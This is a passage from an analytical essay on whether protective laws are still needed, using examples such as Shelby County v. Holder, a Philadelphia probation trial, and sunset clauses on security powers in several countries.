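A year without a fire at 50 warehouses counts as 50 trials, so the upper bound is 3/50, or 6% per warehouse per year. Across all 500 warehouses, that is 30 fires a year. A rate of 40 fires a year is therefore very unlikely, but a rate of 20 is possible, and the monitoring would then still be preventing 18 fires a year. Three years without a fire would lower the bound to 10 fires a year.

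The rule is much less useful for rare catastrophes. Suppose a country has gone 30 years without a terrorist attack using a biological weapon. The upper bound on the yearly chance is 3/30, or 10%. If the true chance were 1% a year, the country would still have a 74% chance of going 30 years without an attack. If an attack did 10,000 units of harm, the average harm would be 100 units a year, enough to justify a programme that cost the equivalent of 20 units a year and prevented most of the risk. To show that the chance was below one in a thousand, the country would need about 3,000 years without an attack. Engineers can shorten the wait by pooling many similar sites, such as 100 dams over 30 years, but only if the dams are alike and fail independently. A country that fears a single national disaster has no such group to pool.

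The absence of a rare catastrophe cannot show that the danger has passed or that the programme against it has worked. Officials have to rely on more frequent events, such as near misses and foiled plots, or on whether anyone still has the means to cause the disaster. This evidence is weak if the theory connecting it to the disaster is weak.

### The Voting Rights Act

In 2013 the US Supreme Court decided a case that depended partly on whether a harm had passed or a law was holding it down. Southern states had kept most Black citizens from voting for the better part of a century. Earlier federal laws had let the government sue over discriminatory practices, but one lawsuit could take 6,000 hours of work, and a state that lost could switch to a new practice. Texas kept Black voters out of primary elections by one method after another, and the Court ruled against it in 1927, 1944 and 1953.

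The Voting Rights Act of 1965 made certain states and counties get federal approval before they changed any voting rule, including district boundaries and the location of polling stations. Under this procedure, called preclearance, they submitted each change either to the Justice Department, which had 60 days to respond, or to a panel of three judges in Washington. They had to prove that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying or limiting anyone's right to vote because of race.

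Under the formula described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), places needed preclearance if they had a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and voter registration or turnout below 50% in that year's presidential election. The formula covered six southern states, 39 counties in North Carolina and one in Arizona. Both the formula and preclearance were due to expire after five years. Congress renewed them in 1970 and 1975, adding places based on figures from 1968 and 1972. It renewed them again in 1982 and 2006, for 25 years each time, without changing the formula. Under the 2006 renewal, whether a county needed preclearance in 2031 would depend on data almost sixty years old.

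Congress reviewed extensive evidence before renewing the Voting Rights Act in 2006. Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2013), writing for the four dissenting justices in *Shelby County, Alabama, Petitioner v. Eric H. Holder, Jr*, counted 21 hearings and a record of more than 15,000 pages. The House passed the renewal by 390 votes to 33 and the Senate by 98 to 0. Congress also committed to reconsidering the extension after 15 years.

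By then the visible figures had changed greatly. In Mississippi, 6.7% of Black citizens were registered to vote in 1965 and 76.1% in 2004, when the white rate was 72.3%. The Attorney General objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the Act's first decade and 0.16% in the last decade before the 2006 renewal.

Shelby County, Alabama, sued in 2010, and on 25 June 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four. Preclearance remained in law but applied almost nowhere. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that voting discrimination still existed and that the Act was largely responsible for the progress, but he held that "current burdens" had to be justified by "current needs" and that Congress could not single out states on the basis of "40-year-old facts". The law's defenders had argued that it deterred covered places from discriminating. The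 Court replied that this argument would make preclearance "effectively immune from scrutiny", because defenders could credit deterrence no matter how clean a state's record became.

Ginsburg thought the majority had mistaken the law's success for a reason to end it. She wrote that dropping preclearance while it was still stopping discriminatory changes was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". She also described how opponents can fault any successful law, calling it unnecessary when its success leaves little recent evidence of the harm and a failure when there is plenty of evidence.

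Both were right about the logic. The objection rate would be low if states had stopped trying to discriminate, but also if they had learned which changes the Justice Department would refuse. Roberts's argument shows that a claim of deterrence needs evidence other than a clean record, but not that the claim is false. The umbrella comparison assumes that states would still try to discriminate without federal review, which was the point in dispute.

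Ginsburg did have evidence that the law was still preventing discrimination. The Justice Department had objected 626 times between 1982 and 2004, compared with 490 times between 1965 and 1982, although objections fell as a share of submissions. States and counties had also altered or withdrawn more than 800 proposals since 1982. In 2001, the mayor and all-white board of Kilmichael, Mississippi, cancelled an election after an unprecedented number of Black candidates entered. The department made the town hold the election, and voters chose the town's first Black mayor.

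Her best evidence came from lawsuits under another part of the Act, which applied nationwide. The covered places had less than a quarter of the country's population but 56% of the successful suits since 1982. Preclearance should have made such suits rarer there, so the excess is hard to explain if the danger had passed. The majority answered that the record showed nothing close to the rampant discrimination of 1965. But that discrimination occurred without preclearance, so the comparison cannot show whether the harm has ended or the law is suppressing it. The majority's criticism of the formula was stronger, because Congress could not use old turnout figures to identify which places still needed watching, even if it could use other parts of the record.

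The Act did allow something close to staged withdrawal. A county with a clean record for ten years could apply to leave, and nearly 200 jurisdictions had done so. But because only places with clean records could leave, their good behaviour afterwards would be weak evidence of how the others would behave if released.

### What happened after the ruling

The Court released all the remaining places at once and left no randomly chosen group under preclearance, so researchers have mostly used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the gap between white and Black turnout grows from 5 to 9 percentage points in formerly covered counties, and from 5 to 7 points in other counties. Researchers using this method would attribute the extra 2 points to the ruling, assuming the gap would otherwise have grown equally in both sets of counties.

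The results conflict. A University at Buffalo summary (2025) describes a study that used nearly a billion voter records from 2008 to 2022 to compare formerly covered counties with similar ones elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the Court had been wrong. Votebeat's *Shelby County decision widened racial gap in voter turnout, new study finds* (2024) covers a study that tried to measure the full effect of policy changes since the ruling. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that the racial turnout gap had grown nationally since 2012, and fastest in places that had needed preclearance. Researchers who tracked registered voters by census block also found that Black turnout fell relative to white turnout, mainly in counties with larger Black and Hispanic populations.

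Other studies found no such effect. One team compared formerly covered counties with the rest of the country and found that the ruling had clearly led to more voter identification laws. But it did not find significantly wider gaps in registration or turnout between white voters and Black or Hispanic voters. An analysis of survey responses checked against official voting records found no wider gap between Black and white turnout. A comparison within North Carolina, where preclearance had applied in only some counties, did not find that minority turnout had fallen.

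Desmond Ang instead studied the counties that Congress brought under preclearance in 1975. His results suggest that the ruling may reduce minority turnout in the long run, according to the Harvard Kennedy School (2018).

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of comparison. Comparing against similar counties can give a different result from comparing against the whole country, and an average across counties can hide a fall in a few of them. The starting point also matters because Black turnout was unusually high in 2012, the last presidential election before the ruling, when Barack Obama was running for re-election. If it later fell back further in the South than elsewhere, the method would wrongly count the difference as an effect of the ruling.

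The Heritage Foundation's *Tenth Anniversary of Shelby County* defends the ruling partly on the ground that registration and turnout in the affected states are still far above their 1965 levels. This is good evidence that the conditions of 1965 have not returned, but it does not show whether turnout is lower than it would have been with preclearance, which is the comparison the keep-or-end condition requires.

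Turnout is also only part of the harm. By 2006, Congress was increasingly worried about changes that weaken minority votes without stopping anyone from casting them. In 2008 the city of Calera, in Shelby County itself, held elections under an unapproved map that eliminated its only majority-Black district, and the Black councilman lost his seat. The Justice Department had to go to court to get the district restored. Turnout studies could miss a case like this, so even if they all agreed, they would not show how much harm preclearance had been preventing.

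### A randomised trial in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's probation department used a much better test to answer a narrower question, whether it could see the least dangerous people it supervised less often. The city had more than 40,000 people on probation or parole at any time. New York City had already let low-risk probationers report to a machine similar to an ATM for about four minutes a month. Their arrests fell, but New York had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether arrests would have fallen anyway.

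Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues (2010), in *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders*, used a statistical model built on more than 30,000 earlier cases to find people unlikely to face a serious charge within two years. According to CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*, the model used a kind of vote, and a case qualified if more than half the votes forecast no serious offence. Nearly 29% of these people had previously faced a serious charge. In September 2007 the researchers randomly assigned 800 of them to lighter supervision and 759 to usual supervision.

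The lighter version required an office visit and a telephone call every six months, while the usual policy required an office visit every month. In practice, the usual group came in only 4.5 times a year and the lighter group 2.4 times, so the trial tested cutting visits by about half. Officers supervised an average of 323 people each in the lighter group and 135 in the usual group.

| Within one year | Lighter supervision | Usual supervision |
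|---|---|---|
| Any new charge | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| A new serious charge | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Time in the local jail | 15.0% | 16.5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers took new charges from court records, so a drop in office visits did not automatically reduce the number of offences they could see. The department then reorganised supervision across the city according to risk, and a follow-up at 18 months again found no increase in offending.

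The trial could still have missed a modest increase. Barnes and colleagues calculate that it had a 97.6% chance of detecting an effect that statisticians call "small". But where 15% of people face a new charge in a year, a "small" effect means a rise to about 22%, which most residents would not consider small. The figures in the table give a 95% range for the difference of about 2.5 percentage points fewer people charged under lighter supervision to about 4.5 points more. The result for serious crime is more reassuring, since the rate under lighter supervision was barely half that of the other group.

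The trial had other weaknesses. After the random assignment, the department found that 17.8% of the lighter group were ineligible and gave them the usual supervision. The researchers rightly kept them in the analysis, because removing them could have made the groups unequal, but this diluted any effect. Just two officers handled the lighter caseloads, so their personalities may have affected the results. The researchers accept that they found no evidence that the reduction was unsafe, but cannot call it "safe" in a scientific sense. They also warn against assuming that a cut from 12 visits to two would have the same result. The trial supports halving supervision for low-risk people but not ending it, because it did not test having no visits.

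Hyatt and Barnes later tested the opposite change, closer supervision, on more than 800 high-risk probationers. Those under closer supervision were just as likely to reoffend as the others and took about as long to do so. They were more likely to abscond, to break the terms of their probation and to go to jail. Officers may have found some of the extra violations only because they were checking more often. If so, a count of violations would have made the stricter programme look more necessary even though it prevented no additional crime.

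## How a sunset clause shifts the burden of decision

Evidence that a harm has passed has no effect until someone acts on it. Philadelphia's probation department could act on its own results because it set the schedule of visits. But most protective functions rest on laws, and changing a law usually requires several people or bodies to agree. With a sunset clause, the law expires unless they agree to renew it.

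Suppose passing or repealing a bylaw in the invented city with the number-plate cameras requires the consent of the council, the mayor and an elected police board. The council and the board now want the cameras gone, but the mayor wants to keep them. If the bylaw is permanent, the opponents have to propose a repeal, which the mayor refuses, so the cameras stay. But if the bylaw expires in December, the mayor has to propose a renewal, and the cameras go when the council refuses it.

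| How many want to keep the cameras | Permanent bylaw | Bylaw with a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Cameras stay | Cameras stay |
| Two | Cameras stay | Cameras go |
| One | Cameras stay | Cameras go |
| None | Cameras go | Cameras go |

If each of *n* actors independently has probability *q* of wanting to keep a function, a permanent law survives with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* and an expiring one with probability *q*^*n*. With three actors and *q* = 50%, these probabilities are 87.5% and 12.5%. If each actor is 80% likely to want the cameras, the permanent bylaw survives 99% of the time and the expiring one only 51%, so with a sunset clause the city would lose a widely supported function about half the time. Real politicians influence one another, which makes the gap smaller.

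A sunset clause also gives bargaining power to those who can block renewal. Suppose the council and the board would accept the cameras if the police deleted every plate record after 30 days. Under a permanent bylaw, the mayor can ignore them, but when the bylaw is about to expire, she has to choose between accepting the deletion rule and losing the cameras. Their threat to let the bylaw expire works only if they would really prefer no cameras to unchanged ones. If she knows they dread being blamed for a robbery in the week after the cameras are switched off, she can offer an unchanged renewal and wait for them to give in.

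### Sanctions that one country could keep in force

A United Nations Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq by 13 votes to none, with no end date. After the war, the Council kept the embargo and said it would lift it only when the Council agreed that Iraq had met all its disarmament obligations, according to the Arms Control Association.

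Any permanent member could veto that agreement. In 1993 the legal scholar David Caron called this a "reverse veto", meaning one permanent member's power to stop the Council from ending a measure it has already adopted. Vague conditions made the power stronger. MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (1995), published while the embargo was still in force, pointed out that the resolutions were ambiguous enough for each permanent member to judge Iraq's compliance by its own standard. Some members thought compliance included how Iraq treated its own population, although the resolution on that subject had no precise criteria.

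Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, notes that the United States used its reverse veto to prevent any easing of the sanctions on Iraq. The trade embargo ended in May 2003, after the US-led invasion had removed the government it targeted. According to Uppsala University, the Council did not end the weapons-related measures until 15 December 2010.

Other permanent members became wary of open-ended sanctions. When the Council imposed an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000, Russia and France insisted on a 12-month limit. The Arms Control Association links this to their criticism of the indefinite sanctions on Iraq. The Council let the embargo lapse the following year, after the two countries made peace. It also put a one-year limit on sanctions against Liberia in 2001. *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette, 2002) describes "the end of unlimited sanctions"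 in the Council's recent practice.

A time limit doesn't change the permanent members' power, but it shifts the advantage from the member that most wants the sanctions to the one that least wants them. The advantage shifts back if the Council instead puts the time limit on relief from sanctions. In a resolution of December 1999, it offered to suspend the sanctions on Iraq for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with inspectors. The United States could then have restored them by vetoing the next suspension. Iraq refused the terms, so nobody tested the arrangement.

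Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, and in return the UN Security Council lifted its earlier sanctions through Resolution 2231. The resolution allowed any of the seven states in the deal to notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which a permanent member that had given notice could veto. This option was to last ten years. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in August 2025, about seven weeks before it ran out, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

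Galbraith calls this device a trigger termination, because someone other than the Council can start the termination at any time. She describes it by who can start the process, what standard they must meet and how long the termination then takes. She thinks the Council should use such triggers more often, though usually with a higher threshold than one state's belief. The threshold matters because, under Resolution 2231, a single government could undo what the whole Council had approved based only on its own belief.

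### The case for temporary laws

The American legal scholar Jacob Gersen set out the general theory in his 2007 article *Temporary Legislation*. Legislators who face a new danger have to act before they know much about it. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know how large the danger is and how the law affects people. Gersen also pointed out that an expiry date moves power between legislatures. The legislature that sets the date decides what a later one must spend its time on, and leaves it to take responsibility for the answer.

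A sunset clause gives legislators better information only if someone collects it. As with the monitored warehouses, legislators cannot learn from years of full coverage how much harm would occur without a programme. The clause gives them an occasion to use evidence from a staged withdrawal, but they have to order the withdrawal well before the vote.

In *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, Lauenroth (2025) applies the veto analysis to US security powers. He argues that four conditions help presidents keep and expand these powers: judges defer to the president, members of Congress avoid risky votes, presidents read their powers broadly and veto attempts to limit them, and secrecy hides how officials use them. He thinks an expiry date helps counter all of these except the judges' deference.

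Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to repeal a permanent power over a president's veto. If every senator votes, the president can keep the power with the support of 34 of the 100. A majority in either house can end an expiring power just by declining to renew it. A minority may be enough, because Senate rules let opponents delay most bills indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to move on. Forty-one senators could end a power this way. Lauenroth puts the figure at forty, but forty opponents would leave the other side with the 60 votes it needs.

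His main example is the authorisation to use military force that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It covered those responsible for the attacks and anyone who had harboured them, and had no expiry date. Supporters in Congress said that its scope was tightly limited and that they could revise it whenever they needed to. Presidents have since cited it nearly forty times, for action in countries including Niger, Somalia and Yemen, and against Islamic State, which did not exist in its later form in 2001. A second authorisation, for the Iraq war in 2002, also had no end date. The Trump administration relied on it in 2020 to justify killing an Iranian general, and Congress did not repeal it until December 2025.

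Lauenroth is too confident in believing that, with sunset clauses, Congress would almost certainly have replaced the 2001 law with a narrower and more accurate one. By his own account, members of Congress would not vote to authorise an air campaign in Libya that many of them privately supported, so they might have been timid enough to renew the 2001 law unchanged every few years. His argument that sunset clauses give Congress leverage is better. If a majority had wanted to renew the authorisation but forbid its use against Iran, the president would have had to accept the restriction or lose the whole power. He also expects officials to disclose more when they have to win a vote, as they did before the 2024 renewal of the surveillance power known as Section 702.

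People who want to destroy a useful power have the same leverage. Congress regularly fails to pass budgets on time, and a lapse in surveillance could do more damage than closing national parks for a few weeks. Lauenroth replies that difficulty in reaching a majority is part of democracy, and that security laws should need majority support like any others. But his own arithmetic shows that a law with majority support can still expire. Majority rule is as good an argument against letting 41 senators end a power that 59 want to keep as it is against the two-thirds needed for repeal.

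### Whether expiry dates help harsher laws to pass

Other critics accept that sunset clauses make powers easier to end, but worry that they also make powers easier to adopt. Emily Berman, an American legal scholar, argued in 2013 that a sunset clause leads legislators to ask how to fix an urgent problem for a few years, rather than what balance between security and liberty they want for the long term. As a result, they may accept powers they would have refused to make permanent.

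Australia's experience supports her. In March 2002 the government introduced a bill to let its domestic intelligence agency, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), question and detain people, even if they were not suspects, to gather intelligence about terrorism. The original bill applied to children as young as ten and would have let ASIO hold people indefinitely in renewable two-day periods, without contact with family or friends. After committee review and long debates, Parliament removed the worst of these provisions. The law that passed in June 2003 still let ASIO obtain a warrant to hold someone for up to seven days.

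According to Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, the government was assured of the opposition's support only after agreeing that the powers would expire in three years. The leader of the opposition called this a "test run". Blackbourn and McGarrity call it a "spoonful of sugar" that made the powers palatable and did little else. When the three years were up, parliament re-enacted the powers for ten years, although a parliamentary committee had advised five. In 2014, before the next scheduled review, parliament extended them again, to September 2018.

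The official who reviews Australia's security laws reported in 2012 that nobody could show him a real or hypothetical case that required the detention power. ASIO had never asked to use it. He made six recommendations to restrain the special powers, and by 2016 parliament had adopted one, which removed an officer's authority to kill someone trying to avoid custody under a questioning warrant. Parliament abolished the detention power in 2020 but kept and widened the questioning power.

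Lauenroth replies that Berman has mistaken correlation for cause. A catastrophe leads legislators to overreact, and some add an expiry date as a precaution because they suspect they are overreacting. Congress overreacted in 2001 and 2002 without any sunset clause, so the clause cannot be the cause of bad laws.

The two American authorisations show that legislators can overreach without a sunset clause, but not that a sunset clause never wins votes for a harsher law. In Australia, there is direct evidence that the clause won votes. Galbraith expects the same at the Security Council, where an easy exit can persuade a doubtful member to vote for a resolution and perhaps to accept stronger terms. She considers this mostly an advantage, because a council that could adopt only permanent measures would often not act at all.

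The advantage of a sunset clause depends on whether the power is likely to expire. Suppose an opposition party puts the burden of a power at 10 units a year and will accept up to 40 units in total. It votes for a three-year law, with a total burden of 30. If later parliaments keep the power for fifteen years, as Australia's had by 2018, the total is 150, and the party has voted for a law it would have rejected had it known how long the power would last. Berman's objection is therefore strong where renewal is almost automatic, but it weakens the more often powers expire. Lauenroth is right that a permanent version of the same law would be worse, but the opposition might have refused to pass one.

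### Choosing the terms

Legislators can make an exit more or less real through the details, most obviously the length of the term. The term has to be long enough to produce evidence. One year is too short even for the warehouse test, which needs a full year without monitoring plus time to choose the sites and publish the results. Very short terms also turn renewal into a habit. But a ten-year term outlasts several parliaments, so few of the people who struck the original bargain will be there to enforce it. Lauenroth leaves open whether the date should fall near an election, when voters are paying attention, or far from one, when members can think more calmly.

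A higher voting threshold for renewal makes expiry more likely, and legislators can raise the threshold over time. South Africa's constitution allows the National Assembly to extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but every later extension needs 60% of its members. A rising threshold suits a danger that should be shrinking, but it would be a poor rule for a permanent one, because just over 40% of members could end a protection that most still thought necessary.

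The effect also depends on whether the date applies to a whole law or to single powers. ASIO's questioning and detention powers expired together. The reviewer found that questioning worked and praised its safeguards, but a parliament that wanted to keep it had to either renew detention as well or separate the two. If detention had had its own date, it would have ended unless a minister defended a power that ASIO had never used. However, separate dates mean more votes, and a legislature with fifty of them will examine few closely.

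Legislators can also require evidence before a vote. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier suggests that they set the criteria for judging a law in advance and fund independent evaluators to apply them. Otherwise, he warns, they may win over opponents by promising a faithful review that never happens, and businesses will not know whether to spend money complying with a law that may soon expire. When the Security Council limited its Liberian sanctions to a year, it said it would consider Liberia's compliance before extending them, but Galbraith doubts that anyone could have made it do so. A stricter clause would bar any renewal until the evidence had been public for, say, three months. A parliament could still pass a new law to get around the clause, as Australia's did when it extended ASIO's powers ahead of the review, but it would have to do so openly.

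These details don't help much if the person who holds the power can also renew it. Congress passed the US National Emergencies Act in 1976, partly because earlier presidents had left emergencies open for decades. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, the president publishes a notice that it will continue. Although this rule resembles a sunset clause, the president can renew the emergency alone, as if the mayor in the invented city could renew the bylaw without giving the council or the board a chance to refuse.

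Congress originally gave itself a way to end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in a separate case that Congress could not revoke powers in that way, and since 1985 Congress has had to pass a resolution that the president can veto. Both houses voted in 2019 to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override the veto.

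More than forty national emergencies were in force in the United States in 2025, most of them supporting sanctions on foreign governments or individuals. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government assets during the hostage crisis in Tehran. It may still be justified, since the United States is still in conflict with Iran. But a president can continue any emergency by issuing a short notice, so dozens of renewals are weak evidence that anyone has examined it.

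### Expiry dates on protections

In April 2025 President Trump used the same device to remove rules. An executive order on energy regulation told a group of federal agencies to write expiry dates into many of their existing rules, which would lapse about a year later unless the agency extended them, for up to five years at a time. The order also covered rules under laws on nuclear safety and endangered species. In October 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate gas and electricity, proposed expiry dates for only several dozen of its rules.

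An American agency that wants to repeal a rule normally has to propose the repeal, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. Under the order, an agency would still invite comments on a rule's costs and benefits, but it could then end the rule by doing nothing. The people who want the protection would have to persuade the agency to act. Many of them will not know that the rule exists, let alone when it expires. People who live near a reactor are less likely to follow such dates than the company that runs it. Security agencies, by contrast, know when their powers expire and have staff to argue for renewal. An expiry date is therefore more dangerous to a protection whose beneficiaries are scattered than to one that an agency will defend.

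The order's premise has some merit. Frazier cites a US rule that requires long-distance lorry drivers to set out warning triangles behind a stopped vehicle, which a driverless lorry cannot do. Regulators have not approved a simple change to allow warning lights instead, and an expiry date would have forced them to decide. But an agency can review an outdated rule on a set date without putting hundreds of others at risk of expiry in the same year, when its staff could not examine them all.

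The order and the National Emergencies Act both leave renewal to a single part of government. Presidents want to keep their emergency powers, so the emergencies continue. An agency whose leaders dislike a safety rule can let it lapse, even if most of Congress would vote to keep it.

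## How often expiry dates have ended security powers

The strength of Berman's objection depends on how often temporary powers end. The laws in this table, from five countries, came up for expiry 47 times in total. The power lapsed on eight of those occasions, about one in six, and in five of the eight cases the legislature later revived at least part of it.

| Power | Term | Renewals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
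| US PATRIOT Act surveillance powers, except the three below | 4 years | 2 short extensions | Permanent since 2006 |
| US business records, roving wiretap and "lone wolf" powers | 1 month to 4½ years | 9 | Lapsed briefly in 2015 and again in March 2020 |
| UK detention of foreign terrorism suspects (2001) | About 1 year | 2 | Replaced in 2005 |
| UK control orders on terrorism suspects (2005) | 1 year | 6 | Replaced in 2011 |
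| UK measures that replaced control orders (2011) | 5 years | 2 | In force, due to expire in December 2026 |
| Singapore's detention without trial (1955) | 5 years in recent decades | 15 | In force until October 2029 |
| US independent counsels (1978) | 5 years | 3 | Lapsed from 1992 to 1994 and again in 1999 |
| India's special terrorism law, TADA (1985) | 2 years | 4 | Lapsed in 1995 |
| Canada's investigative hearings and preventive arrest (2001) | 5 years | None | Lapsed in 2007, back in 2013, lapsed in 2018; preventive arrest back in 2019, lapsed in 2024 |

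### The PATRIOT Act becomes mostly permanent

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001 and set many of its new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Lynch (2017), who spent eight years as chief counsel of the House subcommittee that handled these laws, reports in *The Virtue of Sunsets?* that Congress briefly extended the powers twice and then made all but three permanent. One of the three, Section 215, let the FBI get court orders for business records or any other "tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. Another allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones. The third, the "lone wolf" provision added in 2004, let the FBI monitor a foreigner engaged in international terrorism without linking him to a foreign group or government.

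The deadline did lead Congress to add some safeguards in the same law, several of which Liu (2021) describes in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. A business could now challenge a Section 215 order before a judge, and only three high-ranking FBI officials could approve requests for library or medical records. The FBI also had to tell the court, normally within ten days, when a roving wiretap moved to a new place. But Congress could bargain this way only once over the powers it had made permanent, because they no longer had an expiry date.

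Congress kept expiry dates on the other three provisions, but for years it made little use of the leverage they gave it. Between December 2009 and May 2011 it extended the provisions four times, for between two months and four years. The House passed the last extension at 7:56 p.m., with the powers due to expire at midnight. President Obama was abroad, so a machine signed the bill for him. Lynch counts seven House votes on the three provisions in 2011 alone and considers most of that effort wasted.

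### Short debates in Britain, early votes in Singapore

British ministers usually renew a temporary terrorism power by laying before Parliament an order that both Houses must approve but cannot amend. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes how little time members have spent on these orders. In 2003 the House of Lords debated whether to keep a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Four members spoke, including the minister who proposed the renewal. In 2006 just 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which let ministers restrict where suspects lived and whom they met.

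Parliament replaced control orders in 2011 with the somewhat milder terrorism prevention and investigation measures, or TPIMs. When the first five-year term ran out in 2016, a committee of MPs discussed renewal for 32 minutes. One of them, Richard Arkless, complained that nobody had told the committee how the measures had worked. The full House of Commons then approved the renewal without debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016).

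A renewal passed in an empty chamber may still be right. The same article reports that the home secretary had imposed six new TPIMs in the previous three months, so the government clearly thought them useful. Only two were in force by November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures* (2026), but a power meant for a handful of dangerous people might still be valuable. MPs had no evidence with which to judge whether it was. Neither indefinite detention nor control orders ended because Parliament refused to renew them. Parliament dropped indefinite detention in 2005 after the country's highest court had ruled against it, and control orders ended after a change of government.

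Singapore's Criminal Law (Temporary Provisions) Act dates from 1955, when secret societies were frightening witnesses into silence. It lets a minister detain people without trial or place them under police supervision. Parliament extended the Act for the fifteenth time on 3 April 2024. Devaraj (2024), in *Law allowing detention without trial renewed for 5 more years*, reports that the Act, originally meant to deal with gangs, now also covers unlicensed moneylending, drug trafficking, kidnapping and organised crime.

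The government argued that the courts cannot deal with some criminals because witnesses will not testify. Faishal Ibrahim (2024) told parliament in *Second Reading of the Criminal Law (Temporary Provisions) (Amendment) Bill* that Singapore is too small to hide witnesses by moving them. He described ten gang members who went to a rival's flat in 2021 with a machete and other weapons and, finding he was not at home, beat his parents, brother and sister. Between October 2019 and the end of 2023, the minister issued 86 detention orders and 37 supervision orders, fewer than in the same part of the previous term. The public prosecutor must consent to each order, and a committee chaired by a Supreme Court judge examines it.

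Two members asked whether Singapore still needed the Act now that these crimes were under control, as Faishal Ibrahim acknowledged in his closing speech. The falling number of orders does not show whether the Act is still needed, just as a falling robbery count could not settle the question in the invented city. Faishal Ibrahim said that the true extent of witness intimidation was impossible to measure. He may be right, but parliament could use the same argument to keep renewing the Act forever.

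Singapore's parliament also votes long before the deadline. In a February 2018 speech, *Criminal Law (Temporary Provisions) (Amendment) Bill*, the opposition politician Tan (2018) called the law "this so called temporary Act". It would not lapse until October 2019. Because the government had a large majority and twenty months to spare, critics could not use the expiry date to bargain.

### The bargain over phone records

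Section 215 of the Patriot Act shows that a deadline can make a difference when the votes are close. From 2006, the US government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, covering who called whom, when and for how long. The public learned of this only from the Snowden documents in June 2013. Two years of argument produced no new law before the power came up for renewal on 1 June 2015.

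The House passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which would end bulk collection but renew the rest of the power. In late May the bill fell three votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. Although the bill would have curbed the NSA, its failure was a defeat for the agency's defenders because the power was days from expiring, as the law professor Josh Chafetz explained in The Hill's *A beautiful sunset (provision) for NSA surveillance*. The Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, tried to extend the power unchanged for two months and lost by a wider margin. He then asked the Senate to agree unanimously to shorter extensions, down to a single day, but one Republican and two Democrats objected. The power lapsed, and within two days the Senate passed the House's bill.

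Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records. To see them, the government needed a court order naming something specific, such as a person, an account or a device. Liu notes that the order could not just name a phone company or a state. In terrorism cases, the order could extend one step further, so if Alice had called Bob, an order for Alice's records could also cover Bob's call to Charles.

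The leaks and the courts also helped end the bulk collection. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that two federal appeals courts held the programme likely to be illegal, the first in May 2015, just before the deadline. Judges might eventually have stopped the collection without Congress. But Lynch thinks that without a sunset clause, Congress would have kept arguing and might have left the programme intact. She begins her article by saying that she is "not a fan of sunsets", so her view counts for more than the same claim from Chafetz, who wants sunset clauses used more widely.

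The narrower programme did not last long either. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of call records because phone companies had sent it data it had no authority to receive. By March 2019, newspapers were reporting that the agency might give up the programme.

### Powers that lapsed

The three PATRIOT Act powers were due to expire again on 15 March 2020. Four days earlier, the House had passed a renewal that would have ended the call-records programme. The Senate instead approved a plain 77-day extension without debate, according to EFF (2020). *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools* (Savage, 2020) reports that House Democrats passed a $2 trillion coronavirus relief law and left Washington on 27 March without taking up the extension. In May the Senate passed its own version of the House's bill. The House asked for talks on 1 June, but nothing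 further happened. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the powers as expired.

Neither chamber voted to end these powers, and each passed a bill to keep them in some form. GBH's *With Old GOP Consensus Changed, Senate Set To Resume Debate On FISA* (2020) attributes part of the delay to the pandemic and says Republicans no longer agreed on surveillance. The lapse returned the law to its October 2001 text, which let the FBI demand records from only four kinds of business, such as hotels and vehicle rental firms. An exception preserved the newer powers for investigations that began before the lapse. It is hard to know how much the FBI lost, though the Justice Department had acknowledged in 2009 that it had never used the lone wolf provision.

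America's independent counsel law, passed in 1978 after the Watergate scandal, protected the public from crimes by senior officials. It let a panel of three judges appoint an outside prosecutor when the attorney general asked for one. Sam Dash, former chief counsel to the Senate's Watergate committee, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that Congress corrected the law at each review until 1992, which is roughly how a sunset clause should work. Congress let the law lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994, and let it lapse again on 30 June 1999.

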